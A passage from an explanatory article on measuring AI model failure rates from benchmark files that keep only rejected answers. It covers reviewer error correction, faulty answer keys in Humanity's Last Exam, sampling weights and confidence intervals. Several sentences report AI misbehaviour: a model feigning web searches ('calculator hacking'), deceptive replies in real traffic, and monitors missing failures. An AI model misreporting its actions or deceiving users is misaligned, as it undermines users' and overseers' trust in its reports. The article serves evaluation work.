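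An auditor who checks the 137 rejected answers can find the 57 good ones. But the 20 failures that the reviewer missed are among the accepted answers, which the builders threw away. The auditor can't tell from the file how many failures the reviewer missed, because the 80 confirmed failures could be all the failures there were or only 80 out of 800.

Medical researchers have the same difficulty. To measure how often a screening test misses a disease, they need an independent diagnosis of people who tested negative. But Walter points out in *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity* that doctors usually do the confirming examination only on people with at least one positive result.

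*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a model that checked the work of AI agents handling customer transactions and caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns. In one batch, it flagged nothing. When such a model flags nothing, the result sets no limit on the true failure rate unless people independently check some of the conversations.

### Correcting for known error rates

If builders know how often the reviewer makes each kind of mistake, they can correct the overall rejection rate. The rejected answers consist of the failures that the reviewer caught and the good answers that the reviewer wrongly rejected, so the rejection rate r is

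r = s × p + f × (1 − p).

Solving for p gives the failure rate:

p = (r − f) / (s − f).

Here the reviewer rejected 137 of 2,000 answers, or 6.85%. The corrected failure rate is (0.0685 − 0.03) / (0.80 − 0.03) = 0.05, which matches the true failure rate.

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, named after the epidemiologists who published it in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). They showed that the share of people who test positive for a disease is a bad estimate of the share who have it. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the same formula for failure rates based on a language model's judgments. The formula works only if the judge is better than guessing, meaning s is larger than f.

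A failure-only file doesn't contain enough information to make the correction. Calculating r requires the total number of answers, here 2,000. Estimating s and f requires an independent check of both accepted and rejected answers. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) estimates s and f from a separate set of answers with known labels, which must include both failures and good answers.

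Even with all three numbers, the result can be imprecise. If the builders in the example had estimated f at 2% or 4% instead of 3%, they would have calculated a failure rate of 6.2% or 3.8%. For a model that fails 1% of the time, estimating f at 4% would give a failure rate below zero.

This happens in practice. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a model judged whether recommended titles were in a catalog. For the film dataset MovieLens, one of the judge's error rates was estimated from only three labeled titles, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), the correction reduced the difference between two experimental conditions from 11.3 percentage points to 3.2. The uncertainty interval ran from −14.6 to +19.7, so the corrected result didn't show which condition was better.

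*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that using the same judge error rates for every model biases comparisons between models if the judge treats them differently. Suppose two models both fail 5% of the time, but the reviewer wrongly rejects 3% of one model's good answers and 5% of the other's, perhaps because the second model's style is unfamiliar. Builders who use 3% for both will calculate failure rates of 5% and about 7.5%.

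### Wrong keys, unclear prompts and wrong grading

A reviewer can reject a good answer for different reasons:

- **The key is wrong.** The reviewer compares answers with a reference answer, or key, that is itself mistaken. In a question from the arithmetic benchmark SVAMP, someone has 14 bags of cookies and the model has to say how many bags there are. The key says 2.
- **The prompt is unclear.** More than one answer is defensible, but the reviewer accepts only one. A physics question in *Humanity's Last Exam* depends on a maximum number of load cycles that it doesn't state. The key assumes ten million, but one million is an equally standard choice.
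- **The grading is wrong.** The prompt and the key are fine, but the reviewer misjudges the answer.

These mistakes have different effects when the prompt is run again. If the reviewer made a one-off grading mistake, they will probably accept the next good answer, and the model will seem to have improved. If the answer key is wrong, the reviewer will reject the correct answer every time. If the prompt is unclear, the result depends on which interpretation the model's answer follows.

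Requiring several failures before keeping a prompt therefore helps against random reviewer mistakes, but not against errors in the answer key. If a reviewer wrongly rejects 3% of good answers at random, the chance of rejecting four good answers to the same prompt is less than one in a million. But if the answer key is wrong, the reviewer will reject all four.

*Humanity's Last Exam* shows how much this could matter. Only about 13,000 of more than 70,000 attempts got past its model filter. If 5% of the attempts had a wrong answer key and all of those got through, about 27% of the questions sent to reviewers would have had one. The 5% is hypothetical, but several groups have since checked the published questions.

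### Audits of Humanity's Last Exam

In July 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, audited the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions and reported that published research directly contradicted about 29% of the answers. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that FutureHouse checked 321 questions using a literature-search agent and independent experts. The audit found support for about half of the answers, and the remaining fifth or so depended on interpretation.

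One question asks how long an opened single-dose ampule of medicine stays usable in a sterile environment. The answer key gives one hour. The auditors read the pharmacy standard as applying that limit to vials but not ampules, and an independent expert agreed that staff should use an ampule immediately.

The exam's makers replied in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the *Nature* version of their paper. They reviewed biology, chemistry and health questions themselves and put the rate of expert disagreement at about 18%. The rate would have been 25%, close to FutureHouse's figure, if one dissenting expert had been enough to count a question as disputed. They estimated a rate of 15.4% for the whole public set after two audits of 200 questions each, in which students from top US universities worked through the questions and discussed suspected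 errors with the authors and organizers.

Their case for using several experts is reasonable. In some disputes, one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that settled the matter and the others didn't. They also say that some answers come from the authors' own laboratory work, which outsiders can't easily look up, and that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option. But they acknowledge that the original reviewers were not expected to verify every solution in full. Even by their own lower estimate, experts dispute about one answer in seven.

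Those disputed answers matter more as scores rise. Suppose 15.4% of the keys are wrong. GPT-4o was marked wrong on 97.3% of the questions at launch, so wrong keys could explain at most 16% of its apparent failures. Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 61.4%, was marked wrong on only 38.6%, so wrong keys could explain up to 40% of its apparent failures.

Physicists have found a similar error rate in their own field. For *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, a study of how well models check each other's reasoning, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) closely reviewed 99 of the exam's physics questions and found that 16 had an incorrect or physically impossible reference answer. They also dropped ambiguous or self-contradictory questions. The 99 were text-only and required several steps of reasoning and an exact answer, so the rate may differ for the exam's other physics questions.

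#### What happens to scores after repairs

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked all 2,500 questions. Outside experts reviewed each question, and several models tried to solve it. An internal team then approved 668 questions as they stood, repaired 1,143, and marked 689 as uncertain.

This doesn't mean three quarters of the exam is wrong. Some repairs changed only the explanation, which has no effect on scores, and "uncertain" often means the team couldn't verify the answer. Among the mathematics questions the team didn't approve at first, it judged 37% of the answers definitely wrong.

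After the repairs, models scored roughly 8 to 12 percentage points higher on the exam's text-only questions. GPT-5.2 rose from 33.4% to 43.3%, so about 15% of its apparent failures disappeared. On the questions whose wording or answer the team had changed, the effect was much larger:

| Model | Score before repairs | Score after repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19.0% | 48.9% |
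| GPT-5.2 | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7.9% | 47.5% |

Claude Opus 4.6 was ahead of GPT-5.2 on these questions before the repairs and behind it afterward. DeepSeek-V3.2 nearly caught up with the others.

Some of the gains may not come from fixing unfair rejections. Clearer wording can make a question easier. The team also used models' answers as evidence when it made repairs, which could have biased the new answer keys toward answers that models tend to give.

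### Faults in easier benchmarks

In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) looked at 15 older benchmarks on which models already scored well. They gave samples of the questions to several leading models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong keys, removed badly written questions, and compared the models' failures before and after:

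| Benchmark | Questions with a fault | Share of apparent failures due to faults |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (reading) | 72 of 250 (29%) | 91% |
| MultiArith (arithmetic) | 6 of 174 (3%) | 89% |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 30 of 300 (10%) | 77% |
| TabFact (reading tables) | 30 of 200 (15%) | 75% |
| Winograd (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 5 of 200 (3%) | 10% |
| MMLU high school mathematics | 2 of 270 (1%) | 5% |

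MultiArith and Winograd have about the same share of faulty questions, but faults explain 89% of the failures on MultiArith and only 10% on Winograd. This is because models fail, on average, about 0.2% of the sound questions in MultiArith and nearly 8% of those in Winograd. As in the reviewer example, a few faults can account for most of the apparent failures when real failures are rare.

Across the 14 text benchmarks, Vendrow and colleagues removed 310 badly written questions and corrected only 26 wrong answer keys. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, however, Zhai and colleagues found more problems with the answers than with the questions. Rereading the questions might therefore uncover most of the faults in one benchmark but few of those in another.

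Vendrow and colleagues call their counts a lower bound. They didn't inspect questions on which every model agreed with the key, although some of those could also be faulty.

#### Coding tasks with missing details

Shahidi, Poon and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Factory*, found unclear tasks in benchmarks built at Meta from real changes to its software. A coding agent gets a short description of a change and writes its own version, which GPT-5.5 grades against the version that Meta's engineers adopted. Engineering experts reviewed 58 of these verdicts and considered 40 correct, 13 arguable and 5 wrong.

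All five wrong verdicts were fails. In each case, the description left out details, such as an item's priority, and the grader penalized the agent for not matching them. About 40% of the verdicts in these benchmarks were fails. If the same was true of the sample, roughly one fail in five was wrong.

The experts didn't judge any of the grader's passes to be wrong, but this is weak evidence that the grader never misses a failure. The sample covered only 30 tasks, with one expert per task, and the experts saw the grader's reasoning before they rated its verdict. They may also have found an unfair demand easier to notice than a subtle bug.

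#### The audit of Humanity's First Exam

Even prompts that people find easy can be faulty. Kelly and colleagues audited 251 families of prompts for *Humanity's First Exam* after at least three of four people had solved the main prompt in each family. They removed 115 families (46%) because of ambiguous prompts, wrong reference answers, grading problems or variants that changed the task. The share of faulty prompts was probably lower than 46%, because one faulty main prompt was enough to remove all five prompts in its family.

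The cleanup seems to have worked well. When Claude Fable 5.2 checked rejected answers from the final evaluation for hedging, it also estimated that only 3% of them might be correct.

That check covered only answers that the grader had rejected. The grader also accepted almost 53,000 of the models' answers. If 1% of those were wrong, the grader would have missed about 530 failures, compared with the 5,552 wrong answers it found.

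## What to record in order to estimate a failure rate

Benchmark builders have to decide what to record before they discard the accepted answers. Useful records range from one that takes almost no effort to keep to one that triples the amount of reviewing.

### Count the prompts each model received

The easiest fix is for the builders to count how many prompts they send to each model. In the running example, A received about 333 of the 1,000 prompts, and the reviewer rejected 30 of its answers. Dividing 30 by 333 gives A's base failure rate, 9%. The same calculation gives 12% for B and 15% for C. The builders don't need to save any accepted answers to do this, and they can publish the counts along with the model names and filtering rule that Li recommends disclosing.

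One prompt total for all the models isn't enough unless the builders are sure they divided the prompts equally. In the earlier variant where A got 600 of the 1,000 prompts, dividing its 54 rejected answers by a third of 1,000 would give a failure rate of 16% instead of the correct 9%.

Prompts the reviewer skipped need their own count. If the reviewer never judged 33 of A's 333 answers, A's failure rate on those prompts could be anywhere from 9% (if all 33 were good) to 19% (if all were failures).

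### Save a random share of the accepted answers

Sometimes counting the accepted answers is impractical, for example because many reviewers work separately and discard answers as they go. The builders can instead have every reviewer save each accepted answer with a fixed probability, such as 10%. The reviewers would save about 30 of A's 303 accepted answers. Each saved answer represents ten, so the builders estimate 300 accepted answers. With 30 rejected answers, the estimated failure rate is 30 / (30 + 300), or about 9%.

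This is less precise than a counter. The number of saved answers would typically fall between 25 and 36, which gives estimates between 11% and 8%. But saved answers, unlike a count, let someone check for failures that the reviewer missed, which is necessary for correcting reviewer error, or run the same prompts on other models.

The builders have to randomly select the accepted answers they keep and record what share they kept. A's file would contain 30 rejected and about 30 accepted answers, so anyone who didn't know that the builders kept only 10% of the accepted answers would calculate a failure rate of about 50%.

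Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, show that ignoring uneven sampling can bias an estimate. They used PRISM, a dataset in which people rated 68,371 chatbot responses from 1 to 100 and chose which response to continue from. The chosen responses averaged 81.7 and the others 54.1. Kawano and colleagues drew samples in which the responses people had not chosen were about twice as likely to appear, then calculated average satisfaction as if every response had been equally likely to be drawn. The bias persisted as the samples grew, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time.

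### Weight the kept prompts

The builders can learn more from the 120 kept prompts by testing each one on the two models that didn't receive it the first time, which takes 240 more answers and reviews. They then know how many of the three models fail on each kept prompt, and therefore its selection probability (m/K), which here is either 1 or 1/3.

*A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe* (Horvitz and Thompson, 1952) gives the standard method for samples like this one, where some items were more likely to be included than others. Each item is weighted by 1 divided by its selection probability. A prompt that had a one in three chance of being kept therefore counts three times, once for itself and twice for similar prompts that the builders probably discarded.

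| Model | Kept prompts on which all fail (weight 1) | Kept prompts on which only this model fails (weight 3) | Weighted failures | Divided by 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 10 | 60 + 30 = 90 | 9% |
| B | 60 | 20 | 60 + 60 = 120 | 12% |
| C | 60 | 30 | 60 + 90 = 150 | 15% |

The weights correct for selection bias. A prompt with selection probability π adds 1/π to the total if the builders keep it and 0 if they don't, so on average it adds π × 1/π = 1, the same as in a complete count.

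The weighted estimate is also more precise than the counter's. Random assignment shifts the counter's estimate of A's rate on this pool by about 1.3 percentage points either way, but the weighted estimate by only 0.8. The 60 shared failures are in the file whichever model was assigned, so chance affects only which of A's other 30 failures are in it.

Weighting also corrects the earlier reversed ranking, in which A had the best re-run rate despite failing most often. The builders kept 40 prompts on which only A failed and 60 on which both B and C failed. Weighting the first group by 3 and the second by 1.5 gives 120 failures for A and 90 each for B and C, which is the right order.

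#### The weights don't replace the pool size

Calculating the last column of the table still requires the total number of prompts, 1,000. In the pool of 10,000 prompts, A's weighted total would also be 90, but its failure rate would be 0.9%.

Survey statisticians often add up the weights to estimate the size of the population. Here the sum is 60 + 60 × 3 = 240, which counts only the failure-exposing prompts. Dividing by it would give A a failure rate of 37.5%. The other 760 prompts had no chance of being kept, so no kept prompt represents them.

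For A, B and C this affects only the denominator, because none of them fails on those 760 prompts. A model that wasn't used in the selection may well fail on some of them. In the earlier example, all of model D's failures are on those prompts, so its weighted total would be zero even though its base failure rate is 10%.

#### When answers vary

With real models, the chance of keeping a prompt depends on how often each model fails on it, which nobody knows exactly. A careless estimate can make the calculated failure rate badly wrong.

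Suppose each of three models has an independent 10% chance of failing on each of 1,000 prompts. The builders ask one model per prompt and keep the roughly 100 prompts that produce a failure. Later they run all three models on those prompts and use the new answers to calculate weights. On about 73 of the prompts, no model fails. These prompts have an estimated selection probability of zero, so the builders can't calculate weights for them and leave them out. Using the remaining 27, they estimate a failure rate of about 2.7% for each model instead of 10%.

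The builders can avoid this by keeping the stored answer as the source model's result and asking only the other two models, once each. Each kept prompt then has three answers, at least one of which is a failure. If m of the three are failures, the builders' chance of picking one of them was exactly m/3, because they chose the source model at random. This is true even if the models' answers vary from one try to the next. In the example, the weighted estimate now averages 10%.

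*AMLworld-Compact* (2026), which uses weighted samples to test language models on part of a larger dataset, states the general condition that predictions must not depend on which items are sampled. In practice, the builders need to query the other models under the original settings and have the reviewer apply the original standard. If a company has since updated its model, the new answers come from a different model.

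Builders who can't ask the other models might try to estimate selection probabilities from features of the prompts, such as topic or length. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, tested a correction of this kind. They changed a step in an arithmetic task and checked whether the model's answer changed to match. Some researchers run such tests only on tasks the model originally got right. GLM-5.3 passed on 58.1% of those tasks but only 50.7% of all 1,000, so selecting those tasks raised its pass rate by 7.4 points.

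Pan and Pan tried to remove the gap by weighting tasks by their number of operations, since tasks with fewer operations were more likely to be selected. This removed only 23% to 34% of the gap, so the number of operations evidently captured just part of what made a task likely to be selected. Pan and Pan could measure how much of the gap remained because they had also tested the excluded tasks, but someone with just a failure-only file couldn't.

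### Ask every model every prompt

Having all three models answer all 1,000 prompts takes 3,000 reviews instead of 1,000. The reviews give each model's failure rate without weighting and show which failures the models share.

It also makes comparisons more precise. If a batch of prompts happens to be unusually hard, both A and C will fail more often on it, and much of that bad luck cancels when someone subtracts one rate from the other. With shared prompts, the standard error of the difference (the typical size of the random error) depends on the prompts where only one of the two fails. Only A fails on 3% and only C on 9%, so it is

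√((0.03 + 0.09 − 0.06²) / 1,000) ≈ 1.1 percentage points,

where 0.06 is the difference between their failure rates. If A and C each got a separate set of 1,000 prompts, the standard error would be

√((0.09 × 0.91 + 0.15 × 0.85) / 1,000) ≈ 1.4 percentage points.

With separate prompts, each model would need about 1,800 to match the precision of 1,000 shared ones.

Sharing prompts helps even if the builders can review only 1,000 answers. If all three models answer the same 333 prompts, the standard error of the difference between two models' failure rates is 1.9 points, compared with 2.5 if each prompt goes to only one model. The estimate of each model's own failure rate is equally precise either way, but the builders would find fewer distinct failing prompts with shared prompts.

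The gain from pairing depends on how many failures the models share. OpenAI compared GPT-5.5's real replies with simulated ones to the same conversations, and noted that its plotted error ranges might be too wide because they ignored this pairing. When it accounted for the pairing, the ranges barely changed. Violations were rare, and probably few conversations produced one in both the real and the simulated reply.

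### Record when the reviewing stopped

A reviewer who decides to stop at the 20th rejection and reaches it after 400 prompts should report a failure rate of 19/399, or 4.8%, not 20/400, or 5%. Haldane proved in *On a method of estimating frequencies* (1945) that (m − 1)/(n − 1) is correct on average when someone stops at the m-th failure after n trials. The ratio m/n is too high on average because the last answer was bound to be a failure. The correction requires at least two failures.

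With 20 failures, the correction is small compared with the standard error, which is about 1.1 points by Haldane's formula. The correction matters more when the reviewer stops early. If a model fails 10% of the time and the reviewer stops at the first failure, the simple ratio averages 26%.

Haldane's *A Labour-saving Method of Sampling* (1945) explains why someone might want to stop after a fixed number of occurrences. Counting 1,000 blood cells gives 20% ± 1.3 for a common type, which is more precise than many purposes require, but 1% ± 0.31 for a rare one. Stopping after a fixed number of each type gives about the same relative precision for both. With 20 failures, the standard error is a little over a fifth of the failure rate, whether that rate is 5% or 0.5%. The quotas described earlier are therefore a reasonable way to measure failure rates if the builders record how many prompts each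 model needed.

Neither formula works if reviewers stop whenever the result looks striking, so the builders need to choose the stopping rule in advance and publish it with the counts.

### Small counts and zero failures

A failed on 30 of 333 prompts. If the prompts are a random sample from a much larger set, a 95% confidence interval for A's failure rate on that set runs from about 6% to 13%.

The usual shortcut of adding and subtracting two standard errors is unreliable when failures are rare. For 3 failures in 333 prompts, it gives a range from slightly below zero to 1.9%. An exact binomial interval, which excludes only rates that would make the observed count very unlikely, runs from 0.2% to 2.6%.

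Another common method, the bootstrap, draws repeatedly from the collected results to see how much the estimate varies. If the results contain no failures, no draw will contain one, so the interval will run from zero to zero. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) warns that its bootstrap intervals can be too narrow for very small datasets, especially when a model passes a problem almost always or almost never.

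A reviewer who finds no failures in n prompts can be 95% confident that the model's failure rate is below about 3/n. A model with failure rate p gets through n prompts without failing with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. For 333 prompts, the limit is 0.9%. Showing that a model fails less than once in 100,000 prompts would take about 300,000 prompts without a failure.

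### From the reviewers' prompts to real use

Even with all these records, the builders know only how often A fails on the kind of prompts they tried, which may differ from what users ask.

One remedy is to divide the prompts into types (*strata*), calculate a failure rate for each, and weight the rates by how common each type is in real use. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 prompts are medical questions, because the builders were worried about those, but only 5% of users' questions are medical:

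| | Prompts tried | A's failures | C's failures | Share of real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 400 | 72 (18%) | 60 (15%) | 5% |
| Everything else | 600 | 18 (3%) | 90 (15%) | 95% |
| **Failure rate on the prompts tried** | | **9%** | **15%** | |
| **Failure rate weighted to real use** | | **3.75%** | **15%** | |

A's estimated failure rate in real use is 0.05 × 18% + 0.95 × 3% = 3.75%, a quarter of C's overall rate, even though A is worse on medical questions. To calculate this, the builders need to know how many prompts of each type each model received, including those whose answers the reviewer accepted.

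Dividing prompts into many types leaves few in each. Kawano and colleagues used about 27 graded questions for each of a benchmark's 34 task types and found that the estimated accuracy for a type was typically off by 8.2 percentage points. They reduced this error to 5.9 points by also using how often earlier models had answered each question correctly and by combining information across related types.

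Weighting by type assumes that the builders' medical questions are about as hard as users' medical questions. If the builders wrote theirs to make the models fail, 18% is too high, and weighting by type won't correct it.

Weighting also can't correct for prompts that had no chance of selection, because a prompt's weight is 1 divided by its probability of selection, which here is 0. Suppose a fifth of real conversations include an uploaded file, and the benchmark's builders never tried any. If model A fails on 3.75% of the rest, its overall failure rate could be anywhere from 3% to 23%, depending on how it handles files.

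### Failure rates from real ChatGPT conversations

A company that already has users can sample their conversations instead of writing prompts. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, including about 700,000 with GPT-5.4. They sampled uniformly, whether or not anything had gone wrong, and had a model grade the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior.

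They also compared GPT-5.4's failure rates in these conversations with its results on the hard prompts in OpenAI's Production Benchmarks:

| Type of failure | Hard prompts | Real conversations (per 100,000 replies) | Hard-prompt rate divided by real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | about 60 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | about 150 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | about 330 |
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | about 1,200 |
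| Nonviolent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 | – |

No single factor converts the hard-prompt figures into the figures for real conversations. On the hard prompts, graphic violence looks like a much bigger problem than sexual content, but in real conversations sexual content was eight times as common. The hard prompts also produced no failures for nonviolent wrongdoing, although such failures occurred in real use.

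The hard prompts also predicted changes poorly. In 13 cases, the real rate of a type of failure changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. The rate on the hard prompts moved in the same direction in 7 of them, about what chance would produce. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, for example, help with violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1% on the hard prompts but fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 in real conversations.

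Williams and colleagues did better with the simulation described earlier, in which a new model rewrites replies in its predecessor's conversations. It got the direction right in 12 of the 13 cases. Its predicted rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The largest error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies but found 35.2, mainly because the simulation didn't reproduce real conditions closely enough.

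Assuming that GPT-5.4 would fail as often as GPT-5.2 worked about as well as the simulation across all 20 categories, since many rates had barely changed, but that assumption can't be used to predict a change before release.

The team excluded business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The rates may not apply to the excluded conversations, because they had no chance of being selected.

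OpenAI reported a similar figure for GPT-5.2 Thinking, which was deceptive in 1.6% of real traffic. To estimate this, OpenAI took large samples from a trial before the full release, in which some users got the new model, and had another model check the reasoning behind the replies. It reported this figure separately from results on prompts chosen because they had led to deception before.

People outside the company can't sample its conversations, but they can use public ones. Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024. The predicted rates were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 when they used recent ChatGPT conversations. These predictions are too rough to show small differences between models, but they are far closer to the rates in real use than the hard-prompt rates are.

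### Very rare failures

Uniform samples contain few examples of very rare failures. OpenAI says its simulations can't be expected to measure behavior that occurs less often than once in 200,000 messages.

A search that finds no failures can still set an upper limit on their rate. Williams and colleagues searched GPT-5.4's conversations for kinds of misalignment that weren't on their list. They assumed that they would notice any new kind that appeared at least ten times, and they found none. A kind that occurred once in 35,000 conversations would appear about 20 times in 700,000, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times, so any kind they missed was probably rarer than one in 35,000.

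To estimate the rate of rare failures rather than just put an upper limit on it, benchmark builders can sample risky conversations more often and weight the results to correct for the oversampling. Suppose an automatic filter marks 10,000 of a million conversations as risky. Reviewers check 1,000 of those and find 100 failures, then check 1,000 of the other 990,000 and find one. They estimate 10,000 × 10% = 1,000 failures among the risky conversations and 990,000 × 0.1% = 990 among the rest, for an overall failure rate of about 0.2%.

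Half of that estimate comes from a single failure. A 95% interval for the unmarked conversations runs from about 25 failures to 5,500, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.1% to more than 0.6%. But if the builders had reviewed none of the unmarked conversations, they would have had no upper limit on the rate.

Pinterest uses a method like this every day to estimate what share of views go to posts that break its rules. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) explain that popular posts and posts with high risk scores are more likely to enter the sample. The system divides each post's contribution by its chance of being drawn, so the risk scores don't bias the result. It also adds a small constant to every risk score so that even the lowest-scoring posts can be selected. New posts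 without a score get a typical score for the day.

Very uneven weights make an estimate less reliable, so Pinterest's staff also see an *effective sample size*, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. The 120 kept prompts in the running example are equivalent to 240² / (60 × 1² + 60 × 3²) = 96 equally weighted prompts. If 50 prompts had weight 1 and 10 had weight 10, the 60 prompts would be equivalent to only about 21.

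Pinterest also has users' reports of bad posts, but these leave out the bad posts that nobody reported. Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation across Pinterest's policies between the number of confirmed reports and the estimated share of views that went to violating posts.

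## What a collection of rejected answers can show

Builders who kept none of these records can't calculate a failure rate, but their rejected answers can still support narrower claims.

### Proof that a failure happens

A single rejected answer, if confirmed to be wrong, proves that a model can fail in a particular way, no matter how many good answers the builders discarded. The rejection needs checking because the collection also includes good answers that reviewers rejected by mistake.

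A task that every model fails may be too hard, or it may be broken. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) audits such tasks in a benchmark for AI agents that work through a computer's command line. It recommends that benchmark makers publish evidence before they treat a task as too hard for current models. This evidence includes a working reference solution, a check that an agent fails if it does nothing, and proof that the grader can be trusted.

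### The mix of failure types

Developers often sort failures by type to decide what to work on. The resulting mix of types describes failures on the prompts the benchmark's builders tried, and other prompts can produce a very different mix.

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CocoonBench*, gave ten models 200 search tasks that require evidence in at least two languages. They wrote each task in Chinese, in English and in a "designated language" that gives the agent a start on one part of the search. These are the three main types of error, as shares of the errors they could classify:

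| Type of error | Chinese prompts | English prompts | Designated language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used some of the other languages it needed, but not all | 51.3% | 51.4% | 13.5% |
| Switched to the wrong language | 16.7% | 14.4% | 34.3% |
| Used all the languages it needed, but didn't find the evidence | 22.0% | 29.1% | 43.6% |

The tasks are the same in all three columns. A developer who had only the Chinese and English prompts would work on fixing incomplete searches, which are a minor problem in the last column.

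The mix of error types also doesn't show how often each type occurs. Failures to search in all the necessary languages made up 81% of Claude Opus 4.8's errors and 73% to 77% of two DeepSeek models' errors, so the models look alike. But Opus got 69.7% of the tasks right, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash got only 33.8% right. Opus therefore failed in this way in roughly a quarter of its attempts, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in roughly half.

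Kelly and colleagues rightly compare only the order of the categories, not the percentages, when they set people against models on *Humanity's First Exam*. The people and the models answered different sets of prompts, all of which the team had written to make models fail. People did worst on mathematics and algorithms (76%) and best on pictures (84%), while models did best on mathematics and algorithms (98%) and worst on pictures (83%).

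### Checking a repair

A developer who has tried to fix a fault can test the new version on the prompts that led to rejected answers. Some failures would disappear without any fix because of regression to the mean, so the developer has to run both versions on these prompts several times.

*MortarBench* (2026), a test of agents that process mortgage applications, has two sets of documents for each question. A Gemini model was 10.7 times as likely to make an error on the second set after an error on the first as after a correct answer. The ratio was 6.8 for GPT-5.5 and 3.0 for a Mistral model. The paper concludes that most errors come from false beliefs rather than chance, but these ratios don't establish that. A model with a 50% chance of failing on each of 17% of the questions, and no chance of failing on the rest, would also have a ratio of about 10.7. On a second try, it would correctly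 answer half of the questions it had failed.

Only repeated answers to the same prompt can separate these cases. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, therefore collected 40 answers from each model to each prompt. If the old version fails 20 times out of 40 and the new one 6 times, the failure rate on that prompt has dropped by 35 percentage points. The standard error is about 10 points, so the drop is very unlikely to be due to chance.

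The developer also needs prompts that the old version handled well. A new version that refused every request would give none of the harmful answers in the file, and the developer could not tell from the file that it had become useless.

### Training and testing error detectors

Developers can use rejected answers to train or test systems that look for errors, especially if the reviewer noted what was wrong. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2025) presents five datasets for this purpose, covering medicine, mathematics and science, programming, law, and the invented language Lojban. The datasets contain both correct and flawed solutions, with experts' notes on the errors.

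A test of an error detector needs correct solutions as well as flawed ones, since a detector tested only on flawed ones could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. One dataset has 319 medical exam questions, of which a GPT-4 model answered 255 wrongly and 64 correctly. Recchia and colleagues chose this 80% share of wrong answers, so it isn't the model's failure rate on the original exam.

They also tested how well a doctor could judge the model's solutions, using the 222 questions on which at least one of two doctors agreed with the answer key. The doctor was right on 58% of the solutions, whereas rejecting every solution would have been right on 72%. The doctor accepted 92% of the correct solutions but caught only 44% of the flawed ones. If just 5% of the solutions had been flawed, a doctor with the same two rates would have been right on about 90%. A detector's overall accuracy therefore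 depends heavily on the share of flawed answers, so the two separate rates are more informative.

Rejected answers alone are enough to test whether a detector can identify the error in an answer. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o told correct solutions from flawed ones about as well as the leading models did, but it was much worse at identifying the flaw, so the two skills are partly separate. Recchia and colleagues warn that the errors in their datasets may differ from those of a model that is trying to deceive its overseers.

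### Adding a sample of accepted answers

Epidemiologists often study a disease by comparing people who have it (cases) with a sample of people who don't (controls). In this *case-control design*, researchers decide how many of each to include, so the share of sick people in the study doesn't measure how common the disease is. But the comparison can show which habits or exposures are associated with the disease.

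For a benchmark, the cases are rejected answers and the controls are a random sample of accepted ones. Suppose the builders send all 1,000 prompts in the running example to model C, which fails on 150, and want to know whether long prompts are riskier. They save every rejected answer and a random tenth of the accepted ones:

| | Rejected | Accepted, whole pool | Accepted, saved tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
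| Long prompts | 60 | 140 | 14 |
| Short prompts | 90 | 710 | 71 |
| **Total** | **150** | **850** | **85** |

The *odds* of failure are the number of failures divided by the number of successes. In the whole pool, they are 60/140 for long prompts and 90/710 for short ones. Dividing the first by the second gives an *odds ratio* of 3.4. In the saved answers, both odds are ten times higher (60/14 and 90/71), but the odds ratio is still 3.4 because the factor of ten cancels.

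The saved answers don't show the failure rate, however: 64% of them are failures, compared with 15% in the pool.

The sample of accepted answers has to be random and reasonably large. If reviewers saved accepted answers to long prompts twice as often as the others, the sample would contain 28 of them instead of 14, and the odds ratio would drop to 1.7. With 85 accepted answers, a 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from about 1.7 to 6.5, and with all 850 it would run from 2.3 to 4.9.

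#### Several features at once

Builders can study many features together with *logistic regression*, which fits the formula

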